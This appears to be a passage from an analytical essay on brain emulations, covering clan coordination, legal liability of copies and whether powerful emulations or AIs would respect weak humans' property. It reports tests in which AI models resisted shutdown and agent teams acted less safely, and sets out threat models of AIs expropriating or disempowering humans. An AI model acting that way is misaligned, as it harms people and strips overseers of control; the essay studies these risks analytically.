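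Copies can also end up with different aims because they have different assignments. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents built on the same model share a computing budget, with each agent working for a different researcher. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. The Claude teams did better at every size when they had a leader with no jobs of its own that was told to get the most total value from the budget. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that a Claude model that behaved safely alone did not automatically do so in a team of the same models, apparently in part because responsibility was spread across the team. A designated safety lead and a shared written specification were effective at restoring safe conduct.

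Recognising a copy doesn't reliably produce generosity either. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had older models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot, and told some of them that they were playing against themselves. In the first study, most of the models instructed to pursue the collective good contributed slightly less when told this, while those instructed to be selfish contributed slightly more.

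None of these systems is an emulation, and a clan of people who had known since childhood what they cared about might do much better. But the remedies that worked were mostly roles, procedures and written rules, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Shulman's.

How much shared values affect clan size depends on how much of the friction in a large group comes from conflicting aims. Suppose each new member of a clan adds $10,000 a year in value but costs $1 a year in friction with every existing member. The clan stops growing at 10,000 members. If half the friction comes from conflicting aims and shared values remove it, the clan can grow to 20,000, which is Hanson's "somewhat larger". If 99% does, the clan can grow to a million. Wei Dai's view, in a 2019 post called *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, is closer to the second estimate. Dai argued that a company staffed by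 copies of an AI loyal to its chief executive would eliminate almost all its internal coordination costs, including those from office politics, auditing and self-interested employees, and that a country might therefore do best by putting its whole economy under one such AI. Nobody has measured the share of friction that comes from conflicting aims among emulations, and the dispute over clan size depends largely on it.

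### Contracts in place of devotion

Hanson's most practical objection is that emulations could get most of the gains Shulman describes through property, contracts and trade. Farmers who couldn't get enough from their land have long faced starvation and displacement by more efficient farmers, and this didn't require anyone to value the village above their own life. If courts enforce the terms an emulation accepts before copying herself, an employer can run fresh copies of her at their most productive and end them when the workday is over, even if they feel no devotion to the firm.

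This seems right about the gain from using workers at their best, which is probably the largest one. But capturing most of the gain may not be enough in Shulman's kind of market. Suppose a machine produces 100 units of work under ordinary employment, 250 under contracts, and 260 with devoted workers, who need less supervision. Contracts capture 150 of the 160 extra units, but the devoted clan is still 4% more productive, which is enough to drive out everyone else if they earn bare subsistence. Hanson has to argue that devotion reduces output more than it saves on supervision, through the loss of mental agility he suspects, but neither he nor Shulman has an estimate.

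He also argues that clans need property law to protect them from one another, so once it exists, applying it within each clan adds little cost. Modern firms are some evidence against this, because they operate under a working law of contract, yet most don't use lawsuits to settle disputes between their own departments. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of negotiating a new bargain for every task, a theory that Patel also uses to predict much larger companies. A clan that started a million short-term copies every morning would have an even stronger reason to settle their disputes by instruction or habit and leave the courts for serious cases.

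Within a clan, Shulman has the stronger argument when the work is brief and the copies are new. They start with the same memories and loyalties and have little time to develop quarrels. His argument weakens as members specialise and live longer, because the experience that makes them useful also makes them different people. A clan of old specialists would probably need something much like its own legal system.

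His paper offers no substitute for rules between clans. The joint inspectors enforce a treaty, and the unity that lets a clan limit its own numbers does not stop it from raiding its neighbours or protect outsiders who own part of its wealth. Patel expects the copies running an automated firm to know everything about it and its shareholders to know almost nothing. A biological pensioner with savings in a clan's shares would be in the same position as those shareholders. She would be relying on the clan's fear of other clans, and if one clan absorbed the rest, she could rely only on its values.

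## How law would deal with copies, contracts, evidence and punishment

Whatever keeps order within clans, outsiders will lend them money and hire them, and some members will cheat those outsiders. A hypothetical emulation named Ruth runs a bookkeeping business. On Monday she borrows $30,000 from Tom, a biological pensioner. On Tuesday morning she makes three copies of herself. Ruth 2 and Ruth 3 will keep working for as long as they can pay for their upkeep. Ruth 4 is a short-term copy who will clear a backlog of accounts, and Ruth agreed before making her that she would end at six that evening.

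In the afternoon, Ruth 4 sends a client a false invoice for $2,000. If upkeep at human speed costs $10,000 a year, or about $27 a day, and cost is roughly proportional to speed, the stolen money buys about 73 more days of experience. Ruth 4 rents faster hardware and lives through all of them before six o'clock, when the program that runs her erases her files. The client discovers the fraud the next morning. A court has to decide who owes Tom, who is guilty of the fraud, and who can pay the client back.

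### Whether a copy is a person

Ruth 4 can be guilty only if the law treats her as a person and not as Ruth's property. In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), the law professor Hubbard proposed a test for when something artificial should have the right to own itself. It must be able to interact with its environment and to think and communicate in complex ways. It must have a sense of itself and care about carrying out a plan for its life, and it must be able to live in a community with others, based at least on mutual self-interest. Hubbard mainly had intelligent machines in mind, but he thought a human copied into digital form could arguably pass.

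Ruth's emulation should pass if it is accurate, because Ruth would have passed. Ruth 4 should also pass, even though her own plans stopped at six o'clock, because the test is about capacities and she could plan a life as well as Ruth could.

Passing the test would not settle the dispute. Hubbard asks whether the law would regard a digital copy as the same person as the human original, and whether the copy could demand support from the original as a child can. He also asks whether copies of a machine would own any of the original's property, and whether a court could punish all of them for a crime that the original committed. A footnote extends these last two questions to digitally copied humans. Hubbard does not try to answer these questions.

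More recent work is mostly about AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. One is convenience, which is why companies can own property and sign contracts, and the other is moral worth. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood to new entities for convenience. Emulations might need both kinds of personhood. Ruth 4 has as good a moral claim as Ruth, while the clan would be treated as a person for convenience, like a company whose employees are also people.

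*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers rights for "digital people", a broader category than emulations. It says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power. Because anyone with a saved copy of a digital person can bring that person back, it also suggests that the law might let digital people leave certain conditions permanently and forbid others to reload copies that had objected. Without such a rule, Ruth's employer could respond to her resignation by running a copy saved the day before.

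### Three ways to assign the debt and the blame

The law could treat each copy as a separate person, treat the whole clan as one person, or let the parties settle liability by contract before any copying. These rules give quite different results in Ruth's case.

| Rule | Who owes Tom | Who is guilty of the fraud | Who pays the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy is a separate person | Ruth | Ruth 4 | Nobody, unless Ruth 4 left money behind |
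| The clan is one person | The clan | The clan | The clan |
| Contract before copying | Whoever the contract names | Ruth 4 | Whoever guaranteed her |

If each copy is a separate person, only Ruth owes Tom. The others remember signing the loan but did not exist at the time. Ruth could then transfer her business to Ruth 2 and cease to exist, leaving Tom with no one to collect from. Courts can already reverse transfers that debtors make to escape their creditors, and could do so here. They could also let Tom collect from any of the Ruths until he has his $30,000 back. Savings are harder to share, because four people who all remember earning the same $12,000 cannot each own all of it.

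Ruth 4 is clearly the guilty one in this case because she committed the fraud after the copying. If Ruth had committed it on Monday, before the copying, all four would remember doing it. Punishing only Ruth would spare three people with the same memories and motives, while punishing all four would impose four sentences for one crime. A culprit might also erase her memory of the crime. Hubbard raises this problem about computers and cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a human who has forgotten a crime should still face punishment.

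Archives make this problem worse. Suppose the clan starts a new copy from an archive that Ruth 4 saved at noon, before the fraud. The copy has every trait that led to the fraud but did not commit it. If a court punished her, it would be punishing her for her character. If it let her go, any clan could clear a guilty member by replacing her with a copy saved a few hours earlier, before the crime.

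Under the clan rule, Tom and the client can both collect from the whole clan. Hanson expects clans to take on this kind of liability, which has human precedents. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) reviewed a book by the legal historian Mark Weiner and found his explanation coherent: societies without effective courts and police need kin groups to answer for their members, and this rules out some individual rights that people now take for granted. The Cato Institute, introducing an essay by Weiner, describes such societies as stable, rigid and often deeply illiberal. A clan that has to pay for every member's fraud has good reason to read members' messages and stop them from taking risky jobs. It might also refuse to let anyone leave, since a court could still hold it liable for what a former member did.

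A contract lets Ruth decide in advance who will be liable for what. She might make Ruth 2 and Ruth 3 responsible for part of the loan and pay an insurer to guarantee Ruth 4's dealings. Clients could then refuse to deal with any copy who had no guarantee. This protects people who can choose whom they deal with, but not a stranger whose archive Ruth 4 damages by accident. To protect strangers, the law would have to require a guarantee for every copy, much as many countries require drivers to carry insurance.

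In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest a way to choose between separate and collective liability for AI agents, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so the law needs a way to tell them apart. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and may give Betty all her money so that no court can take it. In that case, the law can deter them only by punishing both.

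By this reasoning, copies should be held responsible as a group if they share a goal, and individually if each values its own interests. But a court can't easily tell which kind of values a clan has, and a clan with a shared goal would gain by pretending that its members had separate goals.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid this problem with an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The agents in charge would want to share control of its money only with agents who had the same goals, because others might waste or steal it. Companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money. Over time, each surviving company should consist of agents that act together, and no court would have to examine their motives.

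Emulations could use a similar arrangement. If Ruth lets Ruth 2 spend from her account but not Ruth 3, creditors learn something about whom she trusts. Arbel and colleagues set aside whether AI agents matter morally, but a human-owned company might in effect enslave its emulated staff if it owned the only hardware they could run on. A clan could put its riskiest work into a company with no assets. Hubbard, discussing complex machines, points out that courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and whoever is behind it, and they could do the same to clans.

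A court can decide guilt and payment separately. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law can punish the employee and also hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killings or the company could easily have prevented them. A court could likewise find only Ruth 4 guilty and still make her clan pay. This combination seems better than either pure rule because it compensates the client without branding Ruth 2 a criminal.

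### Making fraud unprofitable

For someone who cares only about the money, fraud does not pay on average if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain.

Ruth 4 gained $2,000 from her fraud. If clients and police detect a quarter of such frauds, the penalty must be at least $8,000 for her expected loss to match her gain, because 0.25 × $8,000 = $2,000. The penalty is everything she loses if she is caught, including the money she stole.

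| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters a $2,000 fraud |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 50% | $4,000 |
| 25% | $8,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 |

Ruth 4 had no savings and knew she would be gone by six, so no later penalty could affect her. Ruth 2 could not pay $8,000 either. That is almost ten months of her upkeep, and a court that took it might in effect sentence her to death. A clan with 100,000 members could pay it at 8 cents each.

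This compensates the client and, even if Ruth 4 doesn't care about her clan, gives the clan a reason to be careful about which copies it makes and what it lets them do. Suppose that one short-term copy in a thousand would commit a $2,000 fraud. With a 25% chance of detection and a penalty of $8,000, each copy costs the clan an average of $2 in penalties, which equals the average amount each copy takes from clients. That is about 7% of the cost of running Ruth 4 for a day, so it would be worth the clan paying for some tests or having a second copy check the invoices. If the clan only had to return the stolen $2,000 when someone noticed, its average cost would be 50 cents, and it would tolerate much more fraud.

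Since copies from one archive tend to make the same choice, a million of them might nearly all send false invoices. The penalties would total about $2 billion, which the clan might be unable to pay. But similarity helps the police. If ten copies commit the same fraud and the police have a 25% chance of detecting each one, the chance that all ten escape is less than 6%. If catching one led the police to the rest, a penalty of about $2,100 each would be enough to deter them.

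The threat of deletion may deter an emulation no more than a fine would if her copies will survive her. Arbel and colleagues cite tests of AI models that already tended to resist shutdown. The models resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. If emulations are similar, the threat of deletion would deter members of large clans least.

Weak enforcement would also affect who gets copied. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, points out that in a very competitive world, poor enforcement selects for people who cheat in order to look successful. For example, an employer who copies the bookkeeper with the highest earnings may be copying someone whose earnings come from theft.

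### Whether Ruth could agree to Ruth 4's end

Suppose Ruth 4 changes her mind at half past five and asks to go on living. She remembers agreeing to end at six, but Ruth is the one who will benefit from the agreement.

One argument for holding the copy to the agreement is that she made it in the same sense that she did anything else before Tuesday. She relies on the same memories to claim Ruth's qualifications and friends as her own, so she can't easily disown this one promise. She also owes her existence to it. If courts refused to enforce such agreements, nobody would make short-term copies, and many days that the copies would have found worth living would never happen. If ending a short-term copy is like forgetting a party, as Hanson suggests, she also loses little.

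There is also an argument from fairness. When Ruth signed, she could expect to wake up as any of the four, so she had a reason to choose terms she could accept as Ruth 4. Someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice she will get has a similar reason to cut evenly.

But Ruth may not have thought of it that way. If she was sure she would wake up as the original, she was agreeing to somebody else's death for her own profit. A parent can't agree to a child's death, or make the child a servant as a condition of being born, even if the child would otherwise never have existed. Courts today rarely force people to perform personal services, and most legal systems do not accept a victim's consent as a defence to killing. Patients can withdraw consent until an operation begins, which is roughly what Ruth 4 is asking to do.

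The agreement also weakens as the copy gains experience. After an hour of her own experience, Ruth 4 is almost exactly the person who signed. By six o'clock she has lived for 73 days that Ruth knows nothing about, and may have made friends or begun to write a novel. An agreement could prevent this by setting her end in experienced hours instead of by the clock. The case for enforcing an agreed end seems much stronger for a copy who lives for an hour than for one who lives for months, even if both end on the same afternoon.

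Slowing her down might be a compromise. At a thousandth of human speed, her upkeep would cost about $10 a year, which $200 invested at 5% would cover indefinitely, and she would experience almost nine hours each year. The $200 is cheap compared with a human pension, but it is more than seven times the cost of running her for one day at human speed, so a clan that started a million copies every morning would resist paying it. At a millionth of human speed, 20 cents would be enough, but she would experience only about half a minute a year. Like other slow retirees, she would last only as long as the society around her stayed stable.

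In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, the pseudonymous LoadBear (2015) wrote a fictional contract that shows what else the parties would have to settle. Its narrator is an emulation in 2040 who lets anyone download and run him if they follow his terms. Each copy owes the cost of running him, but he must go free if he has no reasonable chance of paying it off. Nobody may torture him. Returning a copy to an earlier state requires his consent, because the contract treats it as much the same as deleting him. If owners no longer want a copy, the contract recommends that they pause him and store the file.

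Two of LoadBear's terms look especially useful. One gives every copy uncensored contact with at least one approved outsider, so that he can check whether his owner is keeping the contract. The other says that only a competent mind can consent, which stops an owner from getting a copy drunk and holding him to what he then agrees to. But an employer with a thousand archived states of Ruth could get around the competence rule by waking each one, offering her the same harsh contract, and copying whichever one accepted. That version might be sober and merely lonely that day, so a court would need to know how many others had refused.

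### Minds as witnesses

*Rules* suggests that a court could also use an archived mind from just before a crime to infer what its owner knew and intended. Suppose Ruth 4 saved an archive five minutes before she sent the invoice. An investigator could wake it and ask what she was about to do. The copy might lie, but he could start again from the same archive and ask something else. He could also test whether the invoice was an honest mistake. If 90 out of 100 copies sent it when they believed the client owed the money, and only 2 did when they knew he didn't, that would be good evidence of a mistake.

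Such experiments show what she was likely to do, but courts usually want proof of what a person did. The experiments also create new people who have committed no crime and would have to relive the same frightening interrogation. If the law treats these copies as persons, each would presumably need a lawyer and some say in whether she continues. *Rules* mentions that close copies of an erased emulation could tell a court about her wishes. Ruth 2 could do this for Ruth 4, but if the clan has to pay for the fraud, her testimony about Ruth 4's intentions would not be impartial.

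Copying could make searches much less intrusive. Hanson imagines a police copy who reads someone's private files and, if she finds no violation, reports only that and then ends. A human detective who searched someone's accounts would remember the names of their clients for years.

Even a very accurate inspector would produce many false alarms, because most businesses are honest. Suppose that inspectors search a million businesses, of which 100 are fraudulent. They detect 90 of the frauds but wrongly accuse one honest business in a thousand. They would report about 1,090 businesses, and only 8% of the reports would be correct. If a second inspector with the same accuracy checked every report, about 81 guilty businesses and one innocent one would still be accused. This works only if the second inspector makes different mistakes, so she should come from another clan. With 81% of frauds detected,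 the penalty needed to deter Ruth 4's fraud would fall from $8,000 to about $2,500.

Clans could also catch dishonest members before they did any harm. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. Ruth 4 might then suspect that an unguarded account was a test. If it was, her clan could end the test at once and take away the rest of her afternoon, which is almost all she has to lose.

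Hanson's other device is a sealed room, which he calls a safe. Suppose the client claims that Ruth's clan knew Ruth 4 was dishonest. The clan says its test records prove otherwise, but those records contain training methods that rivals would want to steal. Each side sends a copy into the room. The clan's copy opens the records, and the client's copy reads them and asks questions. The room then releases a single bit, meaning "settle" or "sue", and both copies end. The client can trust the answer because his own copy gave it, and the clan keeps its training methods secret.

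Someone has to make sure that the room is what it appears to be and that the records are genuine, since a copy inside cannot check with the outside world. A rival who kept coming back with new questions could also learn a great deal, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. A biological client would have no copy to send, so he would have to hire an emulation he trusted.

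Single-use inspectors and sealed rooms both depend on copies ending when they agreed to. If the law let every copy change her mind at the last minute, an inspector could leave knowing a stranger's secrets. A court that refused to enforce Ruth's agreement about Ruth 4 might therefore have to give up some of its best ways of investigating crime, or at least store copies who changed their minds where they couldn't speak to anyone.

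### Stolen minds, hidden copies and slow courts

A thief who copies Ruth's archive gets someone who knows her passwords and believes that she is Ruth. No test of memory or character could distinguish the copy from Ruth. If the thief tricks the copy into borrowing money, the clan rule would make Ruth's clan pay for a crime against one of its own members. An exception for stolen copies would be fairer, but clans would then claim that members who committed fraud were stolen copies.

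Digital certificates like those Arbel and colleagues propose would help here, because a contract would be valid only if the signer had the right key, whatever she remembered. Ruth would have to keep the key on a separate device, since anything she memorised would be copied along with her. *Distributed Human Identity* (2026), which is about AI and robotic replicas of people, suggests spreading responsibility among several parties while tying it to a human source. This would work badly for emulations, because the first scans in Hanson's scenario destroy the brain, so there may be no living human to hold responsible. It would also be wrong to charge a person whose mind was stolen.

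Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from enslaving emulations. If Ruth earns only what she costs to run, a thief who has to pay for her hardware makes nothing. But wages in Hanson's scenario could settle somewhat above that cost. If they were twice the cost, a thief with 1,000 stolen copies of Ruth could make $10 million a year. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty for a year of this would have to be $200 million to deter him. Some thieves would want Ruth's secrets, or want to hurt her, and low wages would not deter them.

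Hidden copies make deletion hard to prove. Ruth's clan can show a court that Ruth 4's machine is empty, but it can't show that no archive of her exists elsewhere. She may have sent one to a private server with the stolen $2,000 and arranged for someone to wake her in a year. A public register of copies could make this harder if data centres refused to run anyone not on it, though it would miss copies on privately owned machines. The registrar would also need a rule for what to count. Caviola and Saad say that parallel copies, merged memories and dormant minds that run only occasionally may make digital minds hard to count.

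Finally, the parties may live at different speeds. At a thousand times human speed, a short-term copy finishes an hour's work in 3.6 seconds, so she could commit a fraud and cease to exist before a human client had read the invoice. If a human court then took a year to decide the case, Ruth 2 would experience the wait as a thousand years. A court of emulations could hold an eight-hour hearing in 29 seconds, but Tom could not follow it and would depend entirely on an emulated lawyer.

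Even an ordinary deadline for lawsuits would cause trouble. If Tom had six calendar years to sue, fast emulations could face claims about things they did 6,000 years earlier in their own experience. If the deadline were six years of the emulations' time, Tom would have to discover the fraud and sue within a little over two days.

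## Whether the strong would keep a law that protects the weak

Even if a court of emulations gave Tom plenty of time to sue, it would protect him only as long as emulations chose to keep it running. He is slow and outnumbered, and he cannot force anyone to repay him.

The philosopher David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that compassion would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could hold no property against their masters' wishes.

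This follows from Hume's account of justice, in which people accept rules about property because each sees that they all do better if everyone keeps the rules. Hart's approximate equality supports restraint in much the same way. Someone who can neither help nor hurt the others gives them nothing in return for holding back. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures are rational, so they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status, but they can't make their masters care about the resentment.

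Hume thought that animals are in this position. He added that Europeans, because of their great superiority, had imagined that the Indians of America were too, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them. Without justice, gentle treatment did not last long there. Hume's other example was women, whom men in many nations kept in something close to slavery. He wrote that men had the physical strength to maintain this tyranny, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men. A group's weakness may therefore matter less if its members have close ties to the strong, as at least some humans would have to emulations.

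Kindness might be enough to keep Tom alive. If supporting each of eight billion humans cost $10,000 a year, the total would be $80 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces today. If the economy doubled every month, that total would be less than 0.02% of output after a year, and emulations with ordinary human sympathy might well pay it. But they would decide how much to give and when to stop. A law of property would let Tom demand his $30,000 from Ruth whether or not anyone felt sorry for him.

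### Why people do not rob retirees

Hanson wrote in 2016 that emulations might leave retired humanity in peace, "just as we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff." His hope rests on more than kindness. He reasons, as with retirement contracts, that robbing the old would endanger an order that everyone else relies on. A worker who helped rob today's pensioners would have to wonder who would respect her own savings, and a bank would have to wonder which of its loans would still be repaid. Each breach would make people expect more, and property and contract could break down.

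Working emulations would have a personal stake in this because they too would eventually have to retire. At a thousand times human speed, a hundred-year career takes about five weeks of calendar time. A long-lived worker would therefore never be more than a few months from needing the same protection as Tom. But short-term copies never retire, and Hanson expects them to be the majority.

Real pensioners are a poor test of the argument because they vote and many of the people who could rob them are their children. Guive Assadi, who defends property rights for AIs, is reluctant to rely on the comparison because humans have special norms about the old. Foreigners may be a better test. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax either group so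 heavily that its property rights become worthless. But both groups do business that governments want to keep, and a retired human might not.

Two invented numbers give Hanson's argument in its simplest form. Suppose the weak own a share h of all wealth. Seizing it would destroy a share L of total wealth, because people who fear being next would stop lending, investing and building. The strong own 1 − h before the seizure and 1 − L after it, so their gain is

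(1 − L) − (1 − h) = h − L.

Seizure pays only when h exceeds L.

| Share the weak own (h) | Share the seizure destroys (L) | Strong own before | Strong own after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 98% | 97% | −1% |
| 10% | 3% | 90% | 97% | +7% |

For a given L, a small holding is safer than a large one. This fits Hanson's scenario, in which the emulations' economy eventually grows so large that humans could live well on a tiny part of it. He expects that emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth by then but wouldn't bother, as long as their cities had energy, raw materials and cooling.

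The calculation treats the strong as a single body, but one clan could rob the weak on its own. Suppose the weak own 2% of all wealth, one clan owns 1%, the other clans own 97%, and robbery causes a 3% loss that falls evenly on all property. If the one clan takes everything the weak own, it ends up with 2.91% of the original total, nearly three times what it had. The other clans fall from 97% to 94.09%. They would gain by spending anything less than 2.91% of the original total to prevent the robbery, but each would prefer the rest to pay. So the argument works only if the clans have some way to share the cost of enforcement, even if everybody can see that robbery is bad for the strong as a whole.

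### How much confidence a seizure would destroy

Assadi argues, in effect, that L is high. If AIs owned property and some of them robbed humans, every AI would have to fear being next, and the robbers would have less to buy because others would work and invest less. He thinks this shared expectation keeps property secure, even without affection or shared values, and even if the owners have nothing left to sell.

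Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. They have the votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but that the biggest reason is that a seizure would damage trust in property. A trillion dollars is less than 1% of American wealth, so even a small loss of confidence would cost the other states more than they gained.

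Daniel Filan, who questioned Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), was not convinced. Alaskans would put up some fight, and other Americans can easily imagine being next because they are in much the same position. Filan thought neither reason would protect humans who produced nothing from AIs that did all the useful work.

Assadi's main historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures probably didn't cause all of this. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas taking shares from people who live on dividends would not directly stop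 any work.

A case in Salib and Goldstein is closer because the victims were a minority. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreign lenders could not collect from imprisoned merchants, so they grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures frightened these lenders because the victims owed them money, but a retired human would more often be the lender. Emulations who had lent money to Tom would want him to stay solvent, whereas Ruth would be $30,000 better off if he lost his right to collect.

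The simple formula also suggests that humans would be in most danger early on, because they would own nearly everything when the first emulations woke. If humans still owned 95% of all wealth when emulations became strong enough to take it, even a seizure that destroyed 80% of the total would leave the emulations with 20% of the original total instead of 5%. Emulations who live from wage to wage might still hold back, since a collapse on that scale could kill them, but fear for property in general would do little to restrain emulations who owned almost none.

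### Who would fear being next

Assadi expects AIs to differ widely in ability. If the most capable ones robbed humans for being useless, the less capable would see that the same could happen to them once better models replaced them. Filan asked about a group of AIs so good that nothing would replace them. Assadi answered that the others might refuse to work for the same wages, and the best AIs could then lose more than they had gained. Filan then pointed out that the best AIs could kill the others too and run more copies of themselves on the hardware. Assadi thought AIs facing this threat might blow up their own data centre so that there was nothing to steal.

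Obsolescence is a safer assumption for emulations than for AIs, since Hanson expects every mind that works for long enough to become obsolete with age. But Filan's reply also applies to emulations. A leading clan that drove out a weaker one could fill the weaker clan's machines with its own members the same day, while human conquerors need a generation to settle the land they take.

Filan also raised the worry that one breach could start a chain reaction. He supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and that once one had done it, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If a thousand clans each had that chance independently, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one would try. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. Among emulations, the clans' police would have to stop the first thief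 before anyone followed her example.

Assadi also argues that the strong have rarely taken everything from the weak. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. According to one history he cites, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In both cases, the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. A retired human has savings but no labour to tax, so these cases are weaker evidence that the strong would spare him.

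The Cherokees did roughly what Assadi would advise. They made treaties with the United States and adopted its farming methods and a similar system of government. President Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them anyway. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers and the later wars became more costly. He blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. If he is right, L was high and the Cherokees still lost their homes, because the people in charge either did not see the harm to their own interests or did not care.

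The clearest total expropriation Assadi knows of took place in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually lost much of their technology. In the nineteenth century, European settlers killed many of them and moved the few survivors to a penal colony. He stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

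He therefore relies on AI developing gradually. Because AIs are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, he expects them to work with humans under human law for a long time, and to be stuck with it when human labour becomes obsolete. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5–10%. He accepts that a single AI able to do everything for itself would have no such reason to respect property. In the interview, he put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at about the same level if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

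Emulations would share the humans' property system from the start if the law let them own property. But uneven skills would not slow their entry into human jobs. The first good emulation of a contract lawyer could do almost all of the lawyer's desk work, and copies of it could fill the profession as fast as employers could buy hardware to run them.

### Taking eggs from a hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their article *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies to arguments like Assadi's. They argue that a man who takes eggs from his hen does not alarm his neighbours, because nobody concludes that he will rob them next. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking everything from humans, and see no contradiction in it.

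This amounts to saying that L is close to zero when a sharp line separates the two groups. If the weak own 2% of all wealth and seizing it destroys only 0.1%, the strong gain 1.9%, so owning a small share does not protect the weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They cannot say when or how the arrangement would end, but they predict that the city's humans would eventually hold almost all the power. Humans who owned most of an economy run by superhuman AIs would be in the same position as the mice.

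Assadi replies that humans cannot trade with animals because animals cannot understand an offer. Humans can understand offers, so AIs could deal with them at whatever level they understand. He compares this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach, whose property is safe from Amazon even though he knows nothing of its legal and software systems. The comparison leaves out the police, who are stronger than Amazon and protect the ice cream seller from it. If the strongest party in a society of emulations were also the robber, no stronger party could protect its victims.

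Filan objected that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them. By Assadi's reasoning, people should hesitate to kill pigs, because AIs might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi conceded that this has not happened. He replied that animals do not keep a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs are coming. The first reply is reasonable, but it means that humans would be safe only while they kept the rules themselves.

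Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to think L would be small. People treat theft from a stranger as a warning because they cannot see into the thief's mind. AIs might be able to check whether a partner was honest by inspecting its mind. Two AIs might also redesign themselves to be easy to read, or jointly build a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not join such arrangements, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

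Assadi calls a jointly built enforcer of this kind a treaty bot and doubts that it would solve the problem. One party could hide a flaw in it during construction, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it. He adds that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. As long as AIs have to predict each other's behaviour from past conduct, an AI that robbed humans would still give the others evidence of how it might treat them. His point about less sophisticated parties seems especially strong, because it puts weaker AIs in the same position as humans.

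If engineers had copied an emulation's brain without understanding it, nobody could read her intentions directly, but her clan could lend a copy of her to a prospective partner for testing. In the interview, Assadi says that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would defraud him. If none of a thousand copies cheated, and none could tell it was being tested, he could be about 95% confident that the true rate of cheating was below 0.3%.

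The same method could show that she robs humans but never emulations, which is what her partner would need to know to keep trusting her after she had robbed Tom. But the result would soon be out of date. At a thousand times human speed, she would live through a century in the five weeks after the test, and her partner would again have to judge her partly by her recent behavior.

The hen comparison also fits emulations less well than it fits AIs, because every emulation comes from someone who was once a biological human, and most would remember it, whereas no farmer was ever a hen. A biological human can also become an emulation by paying for a scan, so taking property from everyone with a biological body would take it from people who might be emulations next year. Emulations could still draw a line by deciding that rights begin with the scan, and a retired emulation might feel quite safe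 under that rule.

### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein agree that AIs should have property but give a different reason. They model humans and AIs as two players with conflicting goals. Each can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other. The table gives the humans' payoff first, then the AIs'.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
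|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

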